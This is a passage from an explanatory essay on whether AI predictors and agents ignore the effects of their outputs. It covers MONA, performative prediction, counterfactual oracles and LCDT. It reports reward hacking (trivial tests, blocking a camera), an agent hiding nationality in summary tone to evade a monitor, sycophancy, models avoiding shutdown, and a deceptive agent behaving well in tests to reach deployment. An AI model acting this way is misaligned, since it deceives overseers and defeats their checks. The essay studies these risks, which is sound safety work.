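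Recommendations change readers in the simulation by design, so it provides no evidence of how much they do so in real services. But it does support the claim that selection can increase how much readers change while the measure of performance stays the same. Developers who try several versions of a model and keep the one with the best results after release are also selecting among whole models, though much less intensively. Choosing the best of 16 versions gives at most 4 bits of information about which parameters are better, and it favors steering only if the versions differ in how they influence users.

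### Reinforcement learning and user feedback

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is a much larger departure from fixed data. Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a model gives the answer y, and let R(y) be the reward for that answer. A standard way to raise the expected reward is to follow the policy gradient

∇E[R] = E[R(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

This has the same form as the steering term, except that training raises a reward instead of lowering a loss. It has no fitting term, because the reward for a given answer does not depend directly on the parameters. Developers can also calculate it far more easily than the news site could calculate its steering term, because they get the probability of each answer from the model. They need only the reward that follows an answer, without having to know how the world will respond to it.

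Anything an answer causes before the reward arrives can affect whether training reinforces that answer. If users give the reward, a model can earn more by changing their mood or opinions as well as by being right. In *MONA*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues mention the familiar result that models trained on human feedback can become sycophantic, telling users what they probably want to hear.

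Developers can reward such effects even if they train only with the log loss. Suppose a model gives flattering and frank answers equally often, and users approve of 90 per cent of the flattering answers and 60 per cent of the frank ones. The developers keep the approved answers and train the model to predict them. Of every 100 answers, they keep 45 flattering ones and 30 frank ones, so the new model flatters users 60 per cent of the time. After another round, the figure is 69 per cent. The first step of this training points in the same direction as the policy gradient with approval as the reward. Nothing in the training run can change the approved answers, but they are in the data because of their effect on users. Data selected for the effects of the model's earlier outputs are therefore not fixed in the relevant sense, even if they exist before the run.

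### Shortening the horizon

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to limit which effects reinforcement learning rewards. Their method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for all the later reward in the episode, so it can reinforce an early step whose only use is to make a later evaluation easier to cheat.

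Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, gives each action credit only for its own step. An agent trained this way might be of little use for long tasks, so an overseer also scores each action according to how much it seems likely to help later on. In state sᵢ, the agent learns to choose the action aᵢ that maximizes

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have the discounted sum of the rewards that actually follow in place of rᴬ. A MONA agent can still learn long strategies, but only those whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

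The researchers compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It received reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agent received less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

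In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that hid the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably, but was more doubtful about the same finances when the researchers changed the teacher to English. Changing the nationality in this way greatly reduced the accuracy of that agent's decisions. It made almost no difference to the MONA agent, which was about as accurate as possible without using nationality.

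The third was a simple grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in, so an agent could earn twice the reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA limits how late an action's effects can occur and still be rewarded in training, but it does not make an agent consequence-blind. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the reward and approval for the present step, but none to control later states or rewards. It therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, as does a value-myopic agent that wants only its overseer's immediate approval. The overseer also approves actions because of their expected effects, so a MONA agent may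 well learn to choose actions for those effects, whereas a consequence-blind predictor would ignore all effects, good or bad.

The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The agent soon learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the summary again, which influenced the frozen copy. The agent was still trained only one step ahead, but the approval score now depended on what its action caused. Selecting among finished MONA agents by their results over whole episodes might bring back some of the same incentive, given what Krueger and colleagues found with population-based training.

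Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems. MONA cannot prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected answer to each test. It would also keep an agent from learning good strategies that no overseer could recognize in advance. Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second Go game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a mistake.

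### Training on text that models wrote

Language models now write some of the text on the web, and later models learn from it. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argue in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* that this will eventually make predictors act on the world. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an organism reduces the mismatch between its predictions and its sensory input, either by revising its predictions or by acting so that the input comes to match them. They compare a language model's training text to sensory input and the text it produces to action. People post the model's answers, carry out its plans and pick up its ways of explaining things, and some of the results reach the next model's training data.

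In 2023 this loop was slow, because developers trained models only occasionally and on old data. Kulveit's *Bridging Predictive Minds*, a paper based on some of the same ideas, concludes that language models otherwise fitted the theory but lacked a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results. The essay expects the loop to tighten with continuous learning, fine-tuning, internet access and greater similarity between successive models. Training could then favor computations that lower the loss by changing the world. For example, the essay imagines a model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. People repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next training run reinforces the same computation if the new model has it. According to the essay, none of this requires the model to have goals or intentions.

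The two-term gradient supports part of this argument. Suppose a model gives explanations A and B equally often, and people repost A three times as often as B. If the next model learns from the reposts, it will give A 75 per cent of the time, and its successor will give it 90 per cent of the time. In each run, the data depend on the previous model's parameters, not the ones being trained, so the steering term is zero. Across several generations, though, reposting works like the filter that kept answers users approved of. An explanation becomes more common because of what people did with it, so models trained only to predict can still shift the world's text, as the essay says.

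This process selects for outputs that people copy, which may not lower the loss. In the example, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.562 and then to 0.325 because the text becomes more uniform. If people preferred to repost whichever explanation was rarer, the text would stay varied, the loss would stay near 0.693, and training would do nothing to counter this. Training would favor changes in the world because they made text easier to predict only if it included the steering term, or if someone selected among models by their losses on the text they had influenced.

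Updating the model more often does not add the steering term either. A model that learned continuously from live data would have the same problem as the retrained model in Izzo and colleagues' example, which settled at −0.5 and never reached the better value of −0.25. Internet access lets a model read about the effects of its earlier outputs, but does not by itself change the model's parameters.

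A reader replying to *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes another route to steering. A predictor trained on records of its own activity would learn how that activity correlates with what it later observes. It could reduce its errors by simulating what it would have done if it had been minimizing them. The two-term gradient doesn't rule this out, because the model would be learning from a correlation, as the Q-learning agent did when it went on cooperating. But the Q-learning result needed special starting conditions, and nobody has shown the effect in a language model. It is also unclear what such a system would steer towards. In active inference, animals act to keep certain strong expectations true, such as the expectation of a normal body temperature. The reader is not sure where animals get these expectations, and thinks a language model would probably steer in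 a quite different direction from animals and humans.

Developers could try to keep model-written text out of the training data, although such text is hard to identify. They could also add more of it to shape a model's predictions about how AI systems behave. The data would then reflect the developers' choices about how models should behave, and the fixed-data argument would hold only if those choices did not depend on the effects of earlier outputs.

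### How far current training relies on fixed data

Developers train the leading assistants with reinforcement learning as well as on fixed data. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that developers were increasingly using multi-step reinforcement learning to train systems based on language models. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they used in their experiments, had already gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the models that most often avoided shutdown in the experiment Thorstad discusses, had also gone through both.

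For these systems, the fixed-data argument applies at most to pretraining, and only within a single run, because recent web text includes the output of earlier models. It covers more of the training of models that only learn to predict text, such as the Pythia models in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but people mostly use those for research.

Reinforcement learning does not erase everything a model learned earlier. In the loan experiment, the researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent got more reward for mentioning the applicant's nationality. The agent still left it out and hid it in the tone of the summary. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that this limited what it tried during reinforcement learning. But this habit only affected the wording, and the agent still learned to write its summaries for their effect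 on the decision that followed.

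## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The fixed-data argument is about training. It leaves open what a model will do once people act on its forecasts, which can change the outcomes it is forecasting. *Performative Prediction* gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it considers them risky, which makes them more likely to default. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when drivers hear that a road will be busy and take a different one.

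Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecasts of whether crowdfunding campaigns will reach their targets. People are more willing to pledge money to a campaign that they expect to succeed, so a high forecast helps. If the newspaper publishes a probability of p for a certain campaign, its chance of success becomes

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

If the newspaper publishes nothing, the chance is 0.5. The developers score the system by its squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the campaign succeeds and p² if it fails. The expected error is therefore

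f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = f − 2fp + p² = 0.3 − 0.1p

Three systems could all be built for accuracy and still give different forecasts:

| System | How it chooses | Forecast | Chance of success once published | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Minimizes its error, counting its own influence | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Fixed-point | Matches its forecast to the outcome, taking the outcome as given | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
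| Counterfactual | Answers as if nobody will read the forecast | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still correct after publication. Here the only fixed point is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

The steering system has the lowest expected error even though its forecast is the least accurate. Even a perfect forecast has some expected error, which is smaller when the event is more certain. It is 0.24 for an event with a chance of 0.6 and 0.16 for one with a chance of 0.8. Announcing 1 makes success more certain, which lowers the system's expected error by more than the exaggeration adds.

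The steering system chooses its forecast for the effect on donors, so it is clearly not consequence-blind, even though its objective favors neither the campaign's success nor its failure. The counterfactual system is clearly consequence-blind, because it would forecast 0.5 even if publishing that figure were certain to ruin the campaign.

The fixed-point system is harder to classify. Its forecast depends on how donors respond, and if f(p) were 0.2 + 0.5p, the forecast would be 0.4 instead of 0.6. On a strict reading, then, its output is not independent of its effects. But the system treats the donors' reaction as a fact about the campaign, like the size of the target, and reports the resulting chance without selecting it to bring anything about. A looser reading, which counts such a system as myopic, seems closer to what researchers wanted from the property, since the system has no incentive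 to move donors one way or the other. This reading works well when there is only one fixed point, because the system then has only one forecast available.

### Several correct forecasts, or none

Now suppose that donors give only if the forecast is at least 0.5. The campaign has a 0.9 chance of success if they give and a 0.1 chance if they don't. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are then fixed points, with the same expected error of 0.09. A system that chooses forecasts only for their accuracy has no reason to prefer either, even though the campaign is nine times as likely to succeed if the forecast is 0.9.

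Ignoring consequences does not determine which forecast the system gives, so something else must. That could be the number at which a calculation happened to start, or it could be a goal. A system with the goal of making the campaign fail could forecast 0.1 every time, and no check of its accuracy would find anything wrong.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a smoother example, in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If p is the published probability of a run, the actual probability is

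f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 0.59 and keeps replacing it with the probability that results, the forecast falls to 0.1. If it starts at 0.61, the forecast rises to 0.9. A difference of two percentage points in the starting forecast therefore determines whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

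A system that compares fixed points by their scores does prefer some to others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring fixed point is never one that lies between others. In the bank example, such a system would never choose 0.6. Squared error gives the other two fixed points the same score, but a less symmetrical rule could give the system a consistent reason to predict runs.

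There may also be no fixed point. Suppose donors help only campaigns that seem to need them, and a campaign's chance of success is 0.9 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.4. The biblical story of Jonah has the same structure. Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, its people repent, and the city survives. If they repented only because of the warning, a public forecast of survival would have been wrong too.

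This can happen only if the response has a sudden jump. If f is continuous, its graph must meet the line f(p) = p somewhere between 0 and 1, and a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends this to forecasts with more than two outcomes. In 1954, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani used the theorem to argue against the claim that social scientists cannot make correct public predictions, and Herbert Simon did the same with election polls as his main case. If changing the forecast always changes the actual chance by at most a constant fraction, below 1, of the change in the forecast, there is only one fixed point.

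### Retraining until the forecast holds

*Performative Prediction* distinguishes two standards that a forecast might meet. Let L(p, r) be the expected error of a report r about the outcomes that follow from publishing p:

L(p, r) = f(p) − 2f(p)r + r²

A forecast p is *performatively optimal* if no other forecast q has a lower L(q, q) than L(p, p), where the outcomes change with the forecast. It is *performatively stable* if no report r has a lower L(p, r) than L(p, p), where the outcomes stay as they are when p is published and only the report changes. For the original campaign, 1 is optimal and 0.6 is stable. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

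Developers can reach a stable forecast without trying to, by retraining on the latest results. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar campaigns and starts by giving each a 0.5 chance. In that round, 55 per cent succeed, so the next version forecasts 0.55. The two versions after that forecast 0.575 and 0.5875, and the distance from the stable forecast of 0.6 halves each time.

*Performative Prediction* proves that this process converges if

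ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the outcomes can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1, and in the campaign it is 0.5. The paper shows that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the guarantee's assumptions is missing.

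Forecasts can fail to settle if readers react too strongly. Suppose that the donors who prefer needy campaigns respond gradually, so that the chance of success falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.1 as the forecast rises from 0.45 to 0.55. There is now a fixed point at 0.5, but ε is 8. If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 0.3, 90 per cent of campaigns succeed, so it raises its forecast to 0.9. Only 10 per cent then succeed, so it lowers its forecast to 0.1, and it keeps switching between 0.9 and 0.1.

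Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. In the example, the first two results, 0.9 and 0.1, average 0.5. A newspaper that used this average for its third forecast would reach the fixed point and stay there.

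When the influence is weak, stable forecasts are close to optimal ones. *Performative Prediction* proves that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the outcome. For the original campaign, this limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4, from 0.6 to 1.

Whether a stable model is good enough depends on what its developers want. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can have a much higher loss than optimal ones, and develop methods for minimizing performative risk directly. A business that pays for each mistake might want such a method. If the newspaper used one, it would end up announcing that the campaign was certain to succeed.

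### Scoring rules and honesty

Most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't influence the outcomes they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes neither the forecaster nor the person who asks for the forecast influences the outcome.

Without that assumption, the best-scoring forecast is hardly ever honest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response f is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the probability that any optimal forecast is also a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. The slope of the newspaper's expected error shows why:

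2(p − f) + f′(1 − 2p)

Here f′ is the rate at which the chance of success rises with the forecast. The first part of the slope pushes the forecast toward the actual chance, and the second pushes it toward whatever makes the outcome more predictable. At 0.6, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.5 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.1, so the system can still lower its error by raising its forecast. The slope is zero at a fixed point only if the forecast has no influence there or the fixed point is 0.5.

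The amount of exaggeration depends on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. If the chance of success were 0.45 + 0.25p, the fixed point would still be 0.6, but the best-scoring forecast would be 0.65, with an actual chance of 0.6125. The exaggeration also depends on the scoring rule. Under the log loss, the steering system would forecast about 0.82 for the original campaign instead of 1, and the actual chance would be about 0.71.

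Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and the quadratic score. They generated 1,000 random linear responses and found the optimal forecast for 948 of them; the other runs took too long. On average, the optimal forecast was 0.10 away from the actual probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point. Real readers don't respond at random, so these averages are not estimates of the errors to expect in practice, but they do show that sizeable errors can arise without a specially constructed example.

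A better scoring rule only partly solves the problem. For events with two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the optimal forecast as close as desired to the actual probability. But these rules penalize errors very unevenly. With an influence as strong as the newspaper's and a permitted error of 0.01, measured across both probabilities, the penalty for a small misreport would be about 360 times as large near two-thirds as near one-half, so a model trained this way might forecast much worse around one-half. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error, and when the influence is small, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to it.

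Audits may help deter manipulation where a scoring rule alone does not. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model with two outcomes. Strictly proper scoring rules still fail to deter manipulation in that model, but a simple class of other rules discourages it.

The newspaper could also ask the system what would follow from each possible forecast, then decide which to publish. When donors care only whether the forecast reaches 0.5, an honest system would report that publishing 0.1 leads to a chance of 0.1 and publishing 0.9 leads to a chance of 0.9. The editors would then choose between the two fixed points themselves. But they could check the system's answer only for the forecast they publish. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier research on experts who predict the results of several options before someone picks one. Even under a proper scoring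 rule, such an expert may have a reason to mispredict, because the predictions affect which option the decision maker picks.

### Training that takes outcomes as given

Another approach is to keep the scoring rule and change how the system learns from it. Treutlein and Hudson, in a post that later became part of the paper with Oesterheld, study what happens when training puts a stop-gradient on the event's probability. This treats f(p) as a constant, so the part of the slope with f′ disappears. For the original campaign, that leaves

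2(p − f) = p − 0.6

Gradient descent raises any forecast below 0.6 and lowers any forecast above it. If it used the full slope, which is −0.1 everywhere, it would raise the forecast to 1.

Developers often get this result without any special instruction. Suppose the newspaper adjusts the system after each campaign by the slope of its squared error on that campaign's result. Ordinary training of this kind follows only the fitting term, so the adjustments average the same slope, p − 0.6.

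Reinforcement learning on the same scores would teach the system to steer the outcome. A system that tried many forecasts and recorded the average error after each would find an error of 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.20 for a forecast of 1, so it would learn to forecast 1. Oesterheld and colleagues name policy gradients and Q-learning as methods with this result. They add that a stop-gradient would not help if developers searched over learning algorithms and kept the one with the best total score, the kind of selection Krueger and colleagues tested.

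Developers could instead judge the system by its *regret*, the amount by which someone else could have beaten its score on the same outcomes. If the system says 1, then 80 per cent of campaigns succeed. A rival who forecast 0.8 for the same campaigns would have an average error of 0.16 instead of 0.20, so the system's regret is 0.04 per campaign. If it says 0.6, no rival without advance knowledge of the results could expect to do better, and its regret is 0. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, average regret goes to zero if and only if the average gap between forecasts and actual probabilities does. Prediction markets can have a similar effect. In the researchers' model, prices settle close to a fixed point if each trader has only a small share of the influence.

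The same difference can arise inside a single system. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a game between two players, which could be two parts of one forecaster. One chooses a forecast to match the other's belief about the event, and the other forms a belief about what will happen given the forecast. If they move simultaneously, the only outcome in which neither could do better by changing its choice is a fixed point. But if the forecasting player moves first and can rely on the other to adjust, its best move is the performatively optimal forecast. The newspaper would forecast 0.6 in the simultaneous game and 1 in the sequential one. The players have the same information and scoring rule in both games. The forecasts differ because the forecasting player treats the other's belief as fixed in the simultaneous game and as something it can influence in the sequential one.

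### Fixed points without self-awareness

A system can also arrive at a fixed point without knowing that the forecasts are its own. Later writers have thought about the problem using Predict-O-Matic, the imaginary prediction machine in Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* supposes that the machine tries to predict a world containing a Predict-O-Matic, which simulates another, and so on down to an innermost machine that has crashed and makes no prediction.

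For the original campaign, the innermost machine publishes nothing, so the chance of success is 0.5. The next machine out predicts 0.5, which makes the chance 0.55. The one outside that predicts 0.55, which makes it 0.575, and each further layer moves closer to 0.6. The newspaper got the same numbers by retraining, but here the machine computes them in a single calculation, and it need not recognize any of the simulated machines as itself to do so.

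If donors respond only to whether the forecast reaches 0.5, the chance without a forecast determines the result. Nobody chooses that result, and the machine has no preference for it. When the chance without a forecast is 0.5, the first layer moves it to 0.9, where it stays. When it is 0.49, the first layer moves it to 0.1.

The machine's record could have a similar influence. Suppose its data show that some forecaster has predicted many bad outcomes and that these predictions usually came true. The machine might reasonably predict another bad outcome, and publishing that forecast would help bring the outcome about. Each success would then strengthen the pattern that the next forecast relied on.

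### Answers that nobody reads

A system doesn't have to choose among fixed points if it forecasts a world in which nobody reads its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose such a system in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They argue that most oracles, which in this literature are AI systems that only answer questions, would still have a motive to manipulate people through their answers. Their *counterfactual oracle* avoids this by choosing each answer as if nobody would ever read it.

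To train one, the newspaper would ask for a forecast, and a random device would erase it, say, one time in a hundred, before anyone saw it. If the device erases the forecast, the newspaper publishes nothing, waits for the campaign to end, and has a program compare the erased forecast with the result. Otherwise, the newspaper publishes the forecast, and the system's reward doesn't depend on what happens next. The system doesn't know in advance which forecasts the device will erase.

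Only the erased forecasts count, and for those the chance of success is 0.5 whatever the system said. If e is the probability of an erasure, the expected penalty is

e(0.5 − p + p²)

This is lowest at p = 0.5 for every positive value of e. If the system output 1 instead, its expected error after an erasure would double from 0.25 to 0.5, with no gain from the forecasts people read. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they do not. Only the second affects the system's reward, so the system has no incentive to influence the first.

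The main practical drawback is that the erased answers go unread. If the newspaper erased one answer in a hundred, it would need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores, and it would lose 1,000 answers it wanted. Erasing more often would provide scores faster but lose a larger share of the answers. The newspaper could not avoid losing important answers by erasing only trivial ones, because the scores would then give little information about how well the system answered important questions.

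*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so everyone gets an answer. But the developers then have no real erasures to test the system's model of a world without its forecasts, so they have to trust that model.

In either version, the answers can be wrong once people read them. The error for the original campaign is only 0.05. If donors respond only to whether the forecast reaches 0.5, publishing 0.5 would raise the chance of success to 0.9, an error of 0.4. For some questions, though, a forecast made without regard to readers' reactions is more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out to be self-negating. A town that asks about flooding wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the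 forecast, so that it can prepare. A fixed-point system would have to account for the flood defenses the town built in response to the forecast, and might report a low risk.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information the system can transmit. This leaves little room for elaborate persuasion, and they argue that it would keep an oracle from persuading its users to release it. The limit helps less with self-fulfilling forecasts. When donors respond only to whether the forecast reaches 0.5, a single "yes" or "no" is enough to determine the campaign's outcome.

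Old questions provide training data without the need to withhold any forecasts. Donors to campaigns that ended before the system existed could not have responded to its forecasts, so training on those campaigns rewards the same answers as training on campaigns whose forecasts were erased before anyone read them. Pretraining a language model on old text is similar. As with Ruth and Daniel, though, we cannot use old cases to distinguish the steering, fixed-point and counterfactual systems, because all three would have given the same forecasts.

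Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI system trained only on historical data may not learn to consider its own effects when it chooses a prediction. If it can still work out from general knowledge how readers will respond, they expect it to settle only on fixed points. This is a reason to think the system is more likely to predict 0.5 or 0.6 than 1, but it is an argument about what such training might produce, not a proof about any particular model.

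Researchers could test for the difference by asking a model about the same campaign twice, telling it once that the forecast will stay private and once that the newspaper will publish it. All three systems would forecast 0.5 in the private case. In the public case, the counterfactual system would still forecast 0.5, the fixed-point system would forecast 0.6, and a steering system that minimized squared error would forecast 1. The researchers would need to know roughly how donors respond to tell whether a public forecast above 0.5 accounts for their reaction or was chosen to cause it.

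## Two formal definitions of ignoring consequences

Whether the fixed-point forecaster counts as consequence-blind depends on how strictly one reads "independently of any effect". Two proposals replace that phrase with exact definitions. Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) is a decision rule under which an agent never expects its present choice to affect anyone's later choices, including its own. Consequence-invariance is a symmetry condition on predictors and their training. Roughly, it requires that swapping futures that the predictor's starting assumptions treat as equivalent makes no difference.

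### Cutting the links to other decisions

Shimi and Hubinger introduced LCDT in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). They wanted to prevent deception but had no definition of it clear enough to build into a system. They decided instead to forbid something broader and easier to state, even though this would also rule out some harmless behavior.

They started from causal decision theory (CDT), which tells an agent to choose the act whose effects it expects to be best. The agent works out those effects from a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first influences the second. For LCDT, the diagram must also mark which items are agents' decisions. The agent then takes three steps:

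1. It finds every path of arrows from its present decision to any other decision, including its own later ones, and cuts the last arrow on each path.
2. It predicts those other decisions from a fixed prior, which is how likely it thought it was to make each choice before it began to decide.
3. It chooses the act with the highest expected value in the altered diagram.

Suppose Daniel, the forecaster who owns shares, would gain $1,000 on them from publishing an inflated estimate and nothing from publishing an honest one. His employer pays him $50 if the estimate is accurate. Under CDT, he inflates it, because $1,000 is more than $50. But the estimate moves the price only through the decisions of traders, so under LCDT he cuts the causal arrow from his decision to theirs. If he thought beforehand that there was a 30 per cent chance he would inflate the estimate, he now expects to make $300 on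 his shares whatever he publishes. With the $50 for accuracy, he expects $350 in total if he is honest and $300 if he inflates the estimate, so he is honest. The difference would be $50 whatever his prior.

The essay's own test of deception has more steps. In each of several rounds, an agent tries to match a person's choice, which it knows in advance. In a last, more valuable round, the person copies the agent if it has failed every earlier round, and otherwise chooses at random between two options. If there are two early rounds worth 1 point each and a last round worth 10, an agent that matches the person in both early rounds expects 2 + 5 = 7 points, while one that deliberately fails both gets 10. A CDT agent therefore fails them. An LCDT agent cuts the arrows from its early choices to the person's last one, so it expects the same score in the last round whatever it does in the early ones.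 It therefore matches the person in both early rounds to get the point for each.

Another problem resembles a safety test followed by release. The agent faces a test with an overseer and then a deployment without one, but it can't tell which it is in. Misbehaving in the test earns 1 point and ends the game, while behaving well earns nothing and leads to deployment. There, misbehaving earns 4 points and behaving well earns nothing. If an agent settles in advance on a probability c of behaving well, it expects

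(1 − c) + 4c(1 − c)

points. This is highest when c is 3/8, so the agent sometimes behaves well in the test in order to reach deployment. An LCDT agent does not believe that it can influence the overseer, so it sees nothing to gain or lose in the test. In deployment, it expects to gain by misbehaving, so it always misbehaves, and its developers find out during the test.

Shimi and Hubinger count that as a success. Hubinger explained in the comments below the essay that LCDT is meant to make sure an agent with bad goals shows them during training, rather than to give it good goals, so that developers can correct the agent and then trust what they see.

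LCDT also stops a forecaster from steering its readers. In the original crowdfunding example, a campaign's chance of success was 0.3 + 0.5p if the newspaper published a forecast of p. Let m be the average forecast that an LCDT system expected itself to publish. The system would take the chance of success to be 0.3 + 0.5m and publish that figure to minimize its squared error. With m = 0.5, it would publish 0.55. If it then set m to its latest forecast each time, it would approach the fixed point, 0.6, by the same steps as the newspaper that kept retraining. It would have no reason to publish 1 to make success more certain. One reader of the essay compares LCDT with the counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will read its answer. LCDT allows for the answer being read, but treats people's decisions as unaffected by it.

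### What LCDT costs, and where it fails

An LCDT agent has no reason to ask someone to open a door, since it does not believe that asking would change what the person does. For the same reason, if it wants only a person's approval, it has no preference among its possible answers. Shimi and Hubinger therefore see its main use as simulation, where it only has to predict what something else would do. Their chief example is HCH, an imaginary person who answers questions with the help of simulated copies, each of whom can consult further copies. Nobody could run HCH directly, but an agent might predict its answers. A CDT agent could have an incentive to alter its own internal model of HCH to make the answers easier to predict, but an LCDT agent would not.

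Weaker versions of the rule lose these benefits. Shimi and Hubinger considered an agent that counts its influence on one further decision but ignores any influence beyond that. Such an agent deliberately fails the early rounds of the matching game.

The guarantee depends on which parts of the diagram are labeled as agents. If an automated program moves the share price and Daniel labels the program as machinery in his diagram, no cut is necessary, and he inflates his estimate. The same could happen with people if the agent modeled a person as a collection of non-agent parts. Shimi and Hubinger suggest that a model trained on human text might learn to mark agents by default, or might imitate people's tendency to see agents everywhere, which would lead it to cut too many links instead of too few. They do not show that either would work.

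In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger, writing as evhub (2021), called LCDT a proof of concept but thought it less natural than he would like, because it has to specify what an agent is. He expected a better solution to use a boundary between a system and the world, with an objective that concerns only what the system outputs across that boundary, not what the output causes.

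Another objection is that the agent acts on beliefs it knows to be false. A reader imagined an LCDT agent deciding whether to burn somebody's kite. The agent can predict that the kite will be gone, but it cannot let this change its prediction of what the person will do next. If it thought beforehand that it would probably leave the kite alone, it must expect the person to keep flying a kite that no longer exists. Hubinger accepted this, saying that the false beliefs affect only the agent's decisions and that the agent can still learn an accurate model of the world between decisions.

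Such false beliefs can lead to harm without any deception. An LCDT agent might delete itself to free disk space, because it assumes its later self will do the same things anyway. It might also badly damage people's plans for a small gain elsewhere. Hubinger replied that developers would see such behavior in training and correct it. The reader thought this missed the difficulty, because an agent that disregards its effects on others would behave unacceptably with almost any goal, and developers might have trouble finding a goal that avoided this.

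Simulation may not avoid the problem either. An accurate simulation of HCH would probably contain parts that count as agents, and an LCDT agent would misjudge any adjustment that worked through them. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern. The agent would have to simulate people without using anything that counts as an agent, and he was not sure it could do so efficiently.

LCDT also does not restrict effects that pass through no agent. An agent that wanted paperclips could start building a factory if it expected its later self to continue the work. This would make the later decision more productive without trying to influence it. With a prior that it would do nothing from now on, the agent would have less reason to start, but it could hardly carry out any task that takes several steps. Similarly, an agent that cannot influence which of two buttons you press can still swap the wires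 behind them. When a reader raised this case, Shimi replied that the agent would not hide the swap, since it would not expect an observer to react, but this helps only if someone checks the wires.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, also questioned whether a myopic system could be useful at all. He argued that if a system produces a design that works as intended for days, something in the system must have reasoned about those days. Hubinger replied that the system could do all that reasoning to give the answer HCH would give, without choosing the answer for its effects. He seems right about this distinction between cognitive myopia and consequence-blindness, but it does not make the answer safe. Another participant objected that a good imitator would also imitate any deception in the process it copied, and Hubinger agreed.

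### Shuffling the future

LCDT specifies which effects an agent leaves out of its calculations. Bengio and colleagues instead propose Scientist AI, in which a predictor without goals of its own answers questions about the world. They want to train the predictor to have no reason to prefer one outcome to another, so that it would not need a decision rule to restrain it.

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. One begins with a prior, P₀, which gives a probability to every set of ways the world might be, and then conditions it on a fixed dataset, Dₙ. The resulting probability of y given x is

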